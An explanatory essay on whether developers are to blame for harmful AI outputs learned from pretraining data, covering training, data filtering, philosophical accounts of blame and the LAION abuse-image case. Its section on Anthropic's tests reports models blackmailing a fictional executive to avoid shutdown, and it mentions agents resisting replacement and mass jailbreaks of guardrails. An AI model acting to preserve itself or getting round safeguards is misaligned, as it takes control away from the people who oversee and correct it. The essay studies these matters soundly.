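# Harmful AI outputs and pretraining data: whether developers are to blame, and what later alignment training can repair

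## How a model is trained, and what it takes to blame its maker

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text and images. Most of this material comes from the public web, so it includes some of the web's slander, racist abuse, pornography and advice on making poisons. Developers then train the model further to make it behave well. Sometimes the finished product still defames someone or explains how to hurt people. There is little agreement about whose fault that is, and the dispute concerns both engineering and what blame requires. Some people attribute such outputs to harmful web content that no developer could have removed completely. Others reply that the developer chose the data and released the product.

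### From web pages to an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring after release.

The data mostly comes from crawls, bulk copies of web pages that automated programs collect. A developer extracts the readable text from each page, throws out copies and rubbish, and chops what remains into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, hundreds of billions of them in a large model) so as to lower this loss:

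$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that came next in the text, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The loss is small when the model gave that token a high probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is true, decent or legal, so a line of abuse from a forum counts as much, token for token, as a line from a chemistry textbook. The obvious way to change that is to remove some text from the collection or repeat other text more often.

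Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions in the style of an exam paper, since web pages contain both. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer who finds a fault later therefore has a strong reason to look for a remedy that takes less time and computing power than starting again.

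All training after pretraining is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example conversations in which the assistant answers the way the developer wants, and trains the model to predict those answers. The computation is much the same as in pretraining, but the text is different and there is far less of it. After SFT, a model answers questions instead of responding with more questions, and it declines some requests if the examples include refusals.

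Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score that predicts what raters would prefer. The developer then has the main model produce its own answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This also makes the model's own bad answers less common, whereas SFT only supplies good answers to copy.

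Actual training departs from this outline in places. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) details one example, a language model called Beam with 501 billion parameters. Beam is open-weight, meaning that Reflection publishes the parameters and anyone can run the model or train it further. To make safety examples for SFT, Reflection gave a model the company's safety policy and had it draft answers with its reasoning. A second model discarded drafts that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection then left the policy out of the training examples so that Beam would learn to follow it without being shown it. An automated judge also replaced human raters in the reinforcement learning on safety. Human preferences still enter such a process, but mostly through the people who write the policy.

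Many developers' products also include a filter, separate from the model, that blocks harmful requests or answers. So a harmful sentence that reaches a user has often got past data cleaning, later training and a filter.

### What "unfiltered" means

Hardly any developer trains on a raw crawl, though people who argue about pretraining data often call it raw or unfiltered. For Beam, Reflection began with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. Leaving out other languages, the English, scientific, mathematical and programming text in those pages came to 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut that to 52.7 trillion, rules based on features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers that score writing quality cut it to 9.7 trillion. Together, these steps removed more than nine-tenths of the 111 trillion tokens. Reflection also chose how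 often to repeat the remaining text. On average, the model went through the English web text one and a half times and the computer code more than twice.

Very little of this had to do with harm. The rules and classifiers selected for quality, and Reflection's tests of its classifier included well-written documents about taboo subjects, which can be high in quality but indecent. The company describes its safety filtering separately and briefly. It removed duplicates (a model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated many times in its training data), removed or masked personal data, and filtered sexually explicit and similar "not safe for work" content. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models. The filtering it describes does not include a search for weapons chemistry, racist abuse or libel, although Reflection writes in its introduction that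 pretraining filtered harmful content.

Other developers use different filters. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a small German-first model for phones. Its developers block web addresses on a list that covers adult sites, phishing, malware and fake news, and they drop any text in which the share of profane words passes a threshold. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that handles both pictures and text, and adds classifiers that scan both for unwanted material. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies "policy-prohibited data" by the meaning of a text rather than its web address.

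These tools miss different things. A list of addresses blocks or allows whole sites, regardless of what individual pages contain. A word list catches swearing but misses a politely worded essay claiming that some races are inferior, and it may remove a frank page about sexual health. A classifier detects only the kinds of content someone trained it to detect.

"Unfiltered" is therefore a matter of degree and only makes sense for a particular harm. Beam's data is filtered for pornography but, going by Reflection's description, not for bomb-making. Hardly anyone defends training on spam and duplicates, and the dispute is about what remains after this routine cleaning.

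### Ability, tendency and the single answer

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

The best language models have overtaken PhD-level experts at helping to design laboratory protocols for work on viruses, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This skill is a capability, and a model that declines every question about viruses may still have it. Someone may be able to bring it out with a cleverer prompt or some further training. Beam's refusal rate measures a propensity instead. In Reflection's own conversational tests, the model refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A single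 output is one event, such as Beam's reply to one of the 11.1% of harmful requests that it does not refuse or steer away from.

A system can have a strong capability and a weak propensity to use it, or the reverse. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which will probably do worse at persuasion tasks even though it has the skills. They also found that when systems have similar capabilities but different propensities, their performance differs in predictable ways.

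Nobody can infer much about either property from one output. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal the next time. The user may also have worked hard to get the answer. The Singapore document mentions a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the guardrails of 19 deployed AI systems. So a complaint against a developer can mean that it built a model able to do the harm, that it released a model inclined to do it, or only that the harm happened once. The last claim is the easiest to prove and the weakest accusation.

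### Four kinds of harmful output

"Harmful output" covers very different things. Instructions for culturing a dangerous pathogen are harmful because they are correct and the wrong person may follow them. The knowledge behind them may be scattered across respectable scientific papers. Toxic language, such as slurs, threats, and sexual harassment, requires no expertise. The words themselves do harm, and the web has plenty of examples for a model to imitate.

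Another kind of harmful output is a false statement about a person. For example, a chatbot may say that a named teacher was convicted of theft when they were not. Researchers call this kind of confident falsehood a hallucination. The accusation may or may not have appeared on a web page first.

The fourth kind is bad conduct by AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a company's computer systems. The harm here is an action. In some test scenarios, agents have acted to avoid being replaced by a newer system, as the Singapore document also notes. Some cases fit more than one kind. For example, a chatbot might encourage a suicidal person's plans over weeks of conversation without writing a single toxic or false sentence, and this failure looks more like bad conduct.

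Some evidence already suggests that these kinds of output need separate treatment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys experiments in which developers removed material before pretraining. Removing whole areas of science or engineering appears to give lasting safeguards, but removing toxic text or filtering to instil refusal does not. An argument that works for pathogens may therefore fail for insults, so anyone who says the data is or is not to blame should specify which output they mean.

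### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing damages

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect the explosion, they don't seem to deserve blame. Likewise, tracing a harmful output to the pretraining data would show what caused it, but not whether the developer is to blame.

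Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it, and it doesn't always match moral blame. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, to govern most advanced AI development until legislators regulate it more closely. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the developer took too little care. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, so a developer could owe damages for something that no one would hold against it morally. Conversely, some victims of a plainly careless developer may have no claim in negligence unless courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries. Ramakrishnan wants courts to do this where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

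Most philosophical accounts of blame share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person or group must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it. They must have been able to know and weigh the possible consequences. And they must have chosen freely. Nobody forces a company to pretrain a model, so in this debate the question of freedom is mostly whether the company had a reasonable alternative.

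Developers clearly have some control, since they select the training data, decide how often to repeat each part of it, and choose when to release the model. But they do not write the answers, which also depend on what the user types and sometimes on how another company has since modified the model. It is unclear how fine-grained developers' control must be for them to be to blame for an output. A developer may be able to make insults rarer across millions of conversations but have no way to prevent a particular one.

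The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to explain when ignorance excuses. John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, which starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign that said what the button does, his ignorance would be his own fault. Most philosophers hold that such culpable ignorance does not excuse, at least not completely. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act". A developer might commit one by training on a dataset without ever sampling it, or by releasing a model without testing it.

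Two disputes about this condition bear on pretraining. The first is about how specific the expectation has to be. Zimmerman and Vargas hold that a person must have believed that an event of just the kind that occurred could follow. Fischer and Tognazzini require only a more general belief, for instance that somebody might get hurt. No one at an AI company foresees that its chatbot will accuse a particular dentist of fraud, though people there may well expect it to say something false about somebody. The second dispute is about whether blame for acting in ignorance must trace back to an act the person knew was wrong. Zimmerman argues that if blame requires awareness, John is to blame for skipping the booklet only if John knew at the time that skipping it was wrong, or is to blame for an earlier lapse that led to it. The same test applies to that lapse, and so on back to a knowing wrong. That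 would excuse many people who act in ignorance, presumably including developers. Philosophers who reject the argument say it can be enough that the person could have found out and should have.

What a careful person would expect also changes with experience. Friedman discusses a programmer who released a "worm", a self-copying program, on the internet when worms were new. It multiplied much faster than the programmer expected, but no one would accept that excuse today. Arguably, a developer who trained on web text before anyone had studied the results is less to blame than one who does the same in 2026.

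The last condition is that the developer had a reasonable alternative. Levy holds that people deserve blame only if they believed they had other options and understood what those options meant. Sartorio disagrees, because a person may believe there is no other option and yet give that belief no weight in deciding. On Sartorio's reasoning, a company's certainty that no filter could find the harmful text is no excuse if it would never have paid for a filter anyway. A developer can always choose not to build the model, so this condition depends almost entirely on what counts as reasonable. That means deciding how much money, delay or lost ability it is fair to ask a developer to accept in exchange for less harm.

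A developer's blame for harmful outputs linked to pretraining data has to be judged one kind of output at a time. For false accusations against real people, it depends on whether the developer's choices about data and later training gave it real influence over how often its model makes them, whether it expected them or would have expected them had it looked as carefully as it should, and whether it could reasonably have done something else to make them rarer. The answers may differ for nerve-agent recipes or for an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, and a court deciding who pays may not require all three conditions.

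## The case that the data lessens the developer's blame

When a model repeats something vile that it learned from the web, it can seem unfair to treat the developer as though its staff had written the words. The argument behind that reaction needs several facts about how models come to behave as they do, and at least two moral claims. A strong version runs as follows:

1. The model produces harmful text because it imitates what people wrote. (Factual.)
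2. No employee of the developer wrote the harmful output or wanted it. (Factual.)
3. Nobody can read the trillions of words in the training data, so the developer could not know everything the model would learn from them. (Factual.)
4. A useful model needs broad data, and broad data includes some harmful text. (Factual.)
5. The developer tried in good faith to correct the model before releasing it. (Factual, although "good faith" already contains a judgement.)
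6. The benefits of a useful model justify some risk of harmful outputs. (Moral.)
7. People deserve less blame for a harm that they did not intend, could not foresee in detail and tried to prevent. (Moral.)

So the developer deserves less blame than it would if an employee had written the output.

A developer can be less to blame than one that wrote the harmful output on purpose and still deserve a good deal of blame. Concluding that it deserves little or no blame would require evidence that it did about as well as anyone could fairly expect.

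The size of the data excuses a developer's ignorance of particular passages, because nobody can read it all. After cleaning, Reflection had 9.7 trillion tokens of text for its Beam model, and a person reading 250 tokens a minute without sleep would need about 74,000 years to read them. But a developer can know without reading a page that the web contains racist abuse, and can have a program look for some of it. Ignorance of particular passages is a good excuse if blame requires expecting an event of just the kind that occurred, as Zimmerman and Vargas hold, but a poor one if a general expectation of harm is enough.

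Imitation explains some outputs better than others. A slur probably repeats a pattern that appeared many times in the training data, whereas an accusation of fraud against a real dentist may be a sentence nobody ever wrote. The need for broad data is also a matter of degree, since developers already discard most of what they collect. That need is a reason to train on the web, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping any particular kind of page.

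It matters more that nobody at the company wanted the harm, because this rules out malice, but the company could still have been careless. The benefits often go to people other than those who bear the risk. For example, a teacher whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief gains little from the help it gives to strangers.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias went further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that nobody deserves blame for some of what learning machines do. The paper predates today's chatbots. It discusses elevators, robot pets and Mars rovers, and mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

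The argument starts from the premise that blame usually requires knowledge and control. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

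Matthias thought nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine. Suppose an elevator system learns from the traffic in an office tower, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, so Matthias considered it unjust to blame the manufacturer. Because the system learns by trial and error, it will make some errors however good its programmer is. And if it runs on a neural network, as language models do, the manufacturer cannot look up what it has learned and can only infer it from tests.

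The programmer thus becomes a "creator of software organisms" and gives up some control to the environment. Society could refuse to use such machines, but Matthias doubted that most citizens would accept doing without them. Using them leaves harms for which nobody is to blame under the usual rules.

Some of this carries over to pretraining. A developer cannot predict a model's answers by inspecting its parameters, and one could say it has given up some control to the web. But the machines in Matthias's main examples, such as an elevator, keep learning after delivery from surroundings the manufacturer has never seen, so the manufacturer cannot test what they will have learned a year later. A language model's parameters are usually fixed by the time the public uses it. Its developer collected and cleaned the text it learned from, and can test the finished model on a million questions before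 releasing it.

Matthias considered whether makers could predict errors statistically, but dismissed the idea in a footnote because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out an error. The statistic cannot predict a particular error, such as the wait on the 34th floor, but it seems relevant to the decision to sell the elevator. A developer that has measured how often its model complies with harmful requests knows roughly what it is releasing, and can deserve blame for accepting too high a rate even if it could not have foreseen any particular answer. Matthias partly allows for this in another footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers.

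### Replies to Matthias

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias's position "fatalism" and contrast it with the "deflationism" of Simpson and Müller, who argued in 2016 that responsibility gaps are neither new nor especially troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse when no one is to blame, and society accepts this as long as everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as technologically feasible.

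For its defence to hold under these conditions, the developer would need to show that no feasible step, including better filtering of the data, would have made the harmful outputs rarer. The harm to the falsely accused teacher also matters, because a large benefit to everyone else doesn't settle whether the developer is to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable, but they doubt that feasibility is the right test because it leaves too much to engineers' judgment. Engineers may honestly believe they did everything anyone could reasonably expect, even when a well-informed outsider would disagree. They compare this with medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of proper care. A developer's good faith is therefore weak evidence that it did enough.

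Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply to the fatalist that people can know that a machine is unpredictable. A car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour is culpable for that decision, even without any idea of which accident will follow. The same reasoning applies to a company that releases a model after barely examining its training data. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that blaming technology developers in this way is more controversial, because they have less power over managerial decisions. They seem to mean individual engineers, so this caveat does little to lessen the blame of executives who approve a release.

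They also worry that if everyone involved can regularly escape blame, people will have less incentive to make the system safe and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. This is a good reason to settle in advance who must prevent which harms, but it cannot show that a particular person deserved blame for something that has already happened.

### Anthropic and the stories about evil AI

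A version of this dispute reached the news in May 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offered an explanation for the results of its earlier tests. In those tests, described in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models with access to a fictional company's email often resorted to blackmail to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic wrote on the social network X that it thought Claude had first picked up the behaviour from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

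The sharpest criticism came from the news site Futurism, where Vermes's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accused Anthropic of placing the blame on "the internet at large". Vermes wrote that avoiding such behaviour is Anthropic's job, so a critic might ask why it couldn't simply accept accountability. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also used the word "blames", but was less hostile. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) attributed the behaviour more broadly, concluding that Claude had blackmailed the fictional executive "because we wrote the script".

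Elon Musk, who founded the rival company xAI, replied to Anthropic with "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Musk added, "Maybe me too." Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, took this as accepting some of the blame, though it could equally be a joke. It would be strange to blame people who write warnings or science fiction about AI. They may have helped to cause the behaviour, but they had no control over what Anthropic trained on or how it trained Claude afterwards. If the data does lessen the developer's blame, that blame doesn't automatically pass to them.

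Naming a cause, as Anthropic did, is different from asking to be excused. A restaurant that traces an outbreak of food poisoning to a batch of oysters has explained the outbreak, but it still chose the supplier and served the oysters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly distinguish culpability from moral accountability, the duty to explain one's actions to others. A company that investigates why its model misbehaved and publishes the answer meets part of that duty, regardless of how much blame it deserves.

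In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical report behind the post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) also give Anthropic's own training a larger part in the blackmail. They considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged it or merely failed to prevent it, and settled on the second explanation. In their account, gaps in safety training had left Claude to fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Even if that prior came from the web, Anthropic decided what the safety training covered, and nearly all of it was ordinary chat, while the tests had Claude acting as an agent with tools.

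Kutasov and colleagues draw no conclusion about blame, and they call the gaps "largely responsible" only in the causal sense. They write that, after the Claude 4 models, it was clear that Anthropic needed to improve its safety training, which is closer to admitting a shortcoming than to making an excuse. Vermes has a better case against the post on X, which begins with the internet and has only one sentence about the company's own training.

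In the document that describes the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic lists pressures such as competition and limited time, then writes, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." It also compares making Claude to raising a child, while acknowledging that it has "much greater influence" than a parent. Neither remark is about the blackmail tests, and the first doesn't specify whether a model's output counts as one of the company's actions. Still, these remarks would make it awkward for Anthropic to argue that it lacked control.

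Leistner points out in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* that Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4 threaten blackmail before it released the model. The tests were contrived and had no real victim, and Anthropic wrote in its original study that it knew of no such case in real use, so releasing the model may have been reasonable. But if the released model had gone on to blackmail someone, Anthropic could not have called the behaviour unforeseeable, wherever Claude had learned it.

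### Developers who have pointed to users

Other companies have argued outright that they are not responsible for their models' outputs. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that its chatbot, ChatGPT, reproduced. According to SpaceDaily, OpenAI claimed that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it. Its reason, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, was that the outputs depended solely on what users typed. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over pictures from its image generator, Stable Diffusion, that bore Getty's watermarks. Stability AI argued that users had complete control over the output, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Both courts rejected the argument, partly because the companies had controlled the training.

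Matthias's account of the operating manual helps show where this defence is plausible. Operators take over responsibility when they know what the machine will do. A user who spends an hour coaxing a chatbot into a forbidden answer has a fairly good idea of what it will produce, unlike someone who types a simple question. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the Munich judges made a similar distinction. They accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but found that simple requests for lyrics did not transfer control.

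Both companies pointed to the people typing the prompts, whereas the argument from data points to the people who wrote the training text. A developer would struggle to make both arguments fully, because if the model learned the behaviour from the web, the user did not produce the output alone.

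## The case that developers answer for the data they chose

The case against the developer starts with its choice of training data. It decided which sources to copy and how much cleaning to pay for, knowing, as any internet user does, that some of the material was vile. It could then test the trained model before deciding to release it. The developer keeps the revenue, while the people whom the model defames or insults had no say in these decisions. On this view, it hardly matters that no employee wrote the harmful sentence, because employees built the model and chose what it would learn to imitate.

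Few developers would dispute these facts. But blame usually requires control, and nobody at the company can step in when the model insults someone. Anyone making this case must therefore explain why choosing the data makes developers responsible for an output months or years later.

### The drunk driver

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe a man, Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid the accident, but people still blame him because it was up to him whether to get drunk. Under what philosophers call tracing, a person who lacks control over an outcome can still deserve blame for it if the blame traces back to something they did freely. They must also have been able to know, when they acted, what the act might lead to. Dan easily meets this condition, since everyone knows or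 should know what alcohol does to driving.

A developer whose model is insulting a user is in roughly Dan's position at the wheel. The developer cannot step in at that point, but it freely chose the corpus, the body of text or images it trained the model on. If it could have expected a model trained on that corpus to insult people, its blame for the insult traces back to that choice.

Drink made Dan a worse judge of the danger, whereas a developer learns more about its model as it works and should have test results by the time of release. The developer can therefore be blamed for the release too, often more convincingly than for the choice of corpus. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also retrain it or take it offline after the first complaints, so it may have all the control that blame requires for later harms. Another difference favours the developer, because driving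 drunk is wrong whether or not anyone gets hurt, while training on web text is ordinary and useful. Choosing a corpus is a fault only if a careful developer would have chosen or cleaned it differently.

### Jeff the jerk

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many cases that seem to call for tracing fail the knowledge test. In one example, Jeff decides at 15 that girls prefer jerks and makes himself into one. In middle age he is a manager who has to lay off some long-serving employees, and he does it rudely. Even if he can no longer help being like this, he still seems to deserve blame, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

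A developer could make the same defence as Jeff, since nobody choosing web pages foresees that a chatbot will falsely accuse a particular dentist. If Jeff's ignorance means that his responsibility can't be traced back to his earlier choice, then the developer's can't be either.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether an outcome is foreseeable depends on how one describes it. The young Jeff could not foresee that he would fire those employees on that day in that manner, and he could not be expected to foresee firing anyone at all. But he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think that is enough. (They also doubt that he has lost control, because people normally assume that even a hardened jerk can behave better.) The accusation against the dentist can also be described more broadly, as the model producing false criminal accusations against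 some real people or, more broadly still, producing text that hurts people.

Vargas anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is becoming "cool" and does not see the bad side of it. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that whatever Jeff called it, he should have expected that he might treat people badly. Developers have also used flattering descriptions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, criticise ALIGN, a Google project that gathered more than a billion captioned images from the web and skipped expensive filtering, on the theory that scale would make up for the "noise". The word fits a photograph of a dog captioned with a file number, but if pornographic pictures keep turning up with the name of the same ethnic group, the errors all go in the same direction and adding more data will not average them out.

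Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks that choosing the right description of the outcome may deal with Vargas's examples but leaves a larger problem. For AI, one worry is that the description can be too broad. Manufacturers can foresee that something will go wrong, but we don't blame them for every accident. A sensible description is specific enough for the developer to take precautions against the outcome, and "something bad" is too vague for that. A developer can look for racist abuse in its data and test how often its model makes false accusations, so it should have had those outcomes in mind.

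Others would do without tracing. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports Matt King's view that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. Applied to AI, this view would blame the developer for the risk it took when it chose the data or released the model. Two companies that took the same risk for the same reasons would then be equally at fault, even if only one of their models hurt anyone. A victim may find this too lenient, but it bases blame on how the company made its decisions, which is what outsiders can judge.

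### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Whether a developer could have expected a kind of harm is partly a question of fact. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that ordinary users cannot predict harmful AI behaviour, while developers could learn to predict much of it but have little incentive to try. The argument is about law, but the claims about people and machines that it rests on matter just as much for moral blame.

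Users misjudge AI systems because they treat them as people. People predict one another by imagining what the other is thinking, and they take fluent speech as a sign of good sense. Neither habit works on a system like Claude, which stocked a vending machine with tungsten cubes when Anthropic let it run a small shop. Rane thinks RLHF makes matters worse. Human raters weed out obvious falsehoods but often reward credible ones, so users are left with the falsehoods that convinced a rater.

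Rane also treats it as well established that models reflect patterns in their training data, including human prejudices, and says researchers have never managed to stop this entirely. Nobody would think to look for some of these patterns. For example, an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow, because most of its wolf photographs had snowy backgrounds. Rane thinks other strange biases probably come from the data in some way too, but finds it unclear how or why models learned them.

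This supports only part of the case against developers. They can expect a model to pick up racism from racist text, but they could hardly have guessed from pictures of wolves that a classifier would rely on the snow. They could, however, have discovered this by testing it on a wolf indoors. How much developers can foresee therefore depends on how much work they do, and Rane concludes that makers of closed systems, those whose code is not public, have a duty to study each model's behaviour, document their efforts to correct it and publish the results.

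Competition and trade secrecy discourage thorough testing, and a company that tests thoroughly may find faults that it then has to fix or admit to. If blame depended only on what a developer foresaw, the safest policy would be not to test. That is a good reason to judge developers by what they would have found if they had tested. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy offers a way to do this by judging ignorance by what people had the capacity to do, and not only by whether they made an earlier deliberate choice. A company with thousands of specialised chips and a staff of researchers has great capacity to find out what its model does.

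But Rane overstates the secrecy by writing that the makers of the main closed systems publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. Anthropic published both the experiment behind the tungsten example and the blackmail tests, despite a real incentive to stay quiet.

Rane also cites research in which people judged a harm more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child. This is a reason to check what people wrote before the harm came to light, especially where children are involved.

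### What people knew, and when

Developers of language models had a clear published warning by March 2021. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed evidence that models pick up stereotypes and abuse from web text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on data that included 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums and 272,000 from unreliable news sites. Its successor GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences even when the prompt was harmless.

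Much of the criticism in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concerns the size of training datasets. When a developer gathers more data than it can describe, it incurs what the paper calls documentation debt. It has no proper record of what the data contains, and there is too much data to document afterwards. The paper proposes that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget covers.

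On this view, collecting trillions of words without knowing what is in them can itself be the lapse that makes a developer's ignorance culpable. Developers could reasonably answer that a model trained only on text they had examined would be much less useful, but they would have a harder time defending a failure to even sample the rest. Bender and colleagues accept that no audit of a model finds every bias. The auditor must know in advance which groups to check for, so even a careful developer would have missed something.

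The best-documented case concerns images. LAION, a non-profit, publishes enormous lists of links to pictures on the web, with their captions, which developers use to train image generators. In 2021 Birhane and colleagues searched one of these lists, LAION-400M, which had about 414 million entries, for everyday words, including "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin. Of the 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", 11,782 (34%) also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. The list of terms was crude (it included "hot"), but LAION's own labels marked only 164 of those 11,782 entries as unsafe. Birhane and colleagues warned that such datasets also capture illegal material, such as images of sexual abuse, which a model might memorise and reproduce.

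LAION knew of this risk. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a researcher asked LAION in 2021 how it handled illegal images. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that the group had tried to remove them but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". LAION then published LAION-5B, with more than five billion links. In August 2022 someone reported an entry that seemed to describe paedophilia, and an engineer who had worked on the dataset answered seven months later.

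*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) confirmed the suspicion (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, took entries that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection centre checked the matches so that nobody at Stanford had to view the images. Thiel then looked for images similar to the confirmed ones. The investigation found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008. Many came from ordinary websites, including mainstream social media, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Thiel called the total a significant undercount,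 partly because databases of known images are incomplete and many of the links had died.

LAION immediately withdrew both datasets. In its first statement, LAION (2023) stressed that it distributed only links and had built its own filters. Eight months later it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking its entries against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. LAION (2024) calls this total an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands, but it covers only images that those organisations already knew about. LAION also complained that it could not act sooner because it had heard of the problem from a journalist one day before the report came out. It conceded that filters alone are not reliable enough and urged others to use the fingerprint lists.

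By the end of 2021, anyone training on this sort of data could know that it contained a lot of pornography and racist material. LAION and its critics had both written that it might also contain child abuse images, but nobody had publicly confirmed this. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, wrote that people had put a lot of effort into looking for such images and found none. American law also makes it a crime to search for them by eye, even for research. But PhotoDNA already existed, and Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have used a similar method before publishing. Fortune (2023) quotes an impression that the dataset's makers were enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. That may explain the weak filter, but people who know they lack experience can ask for help, as LAION did afterwards.

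The companies that used the data also had chances to inspect it. Google's researchers audited LAION-400M, found pornography, slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged it unfit for public use. Google says it never released the first version of its image generator Imagen, the only model it had trained on LAION-400M. Stability AI had funded the development of LAION-5B, so it could hardly claim to be unfamiliar with the dataset. It told 404 Media that it had trained on a filtered subset and then fine-tuned its models to reduce the problems that remained, which shows that it expected the data to cause some.

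Outsiders know this because LAION publishes its lists. Stanford scanned no other dataset for its report. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treated the finding as an extreme example of a wider problem: developers do not keep or share clear records of their training data. It would be unfair to put all the blame on the most open organisation while others escape it by keeping their data private.

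### Foreseeing the kind of harm

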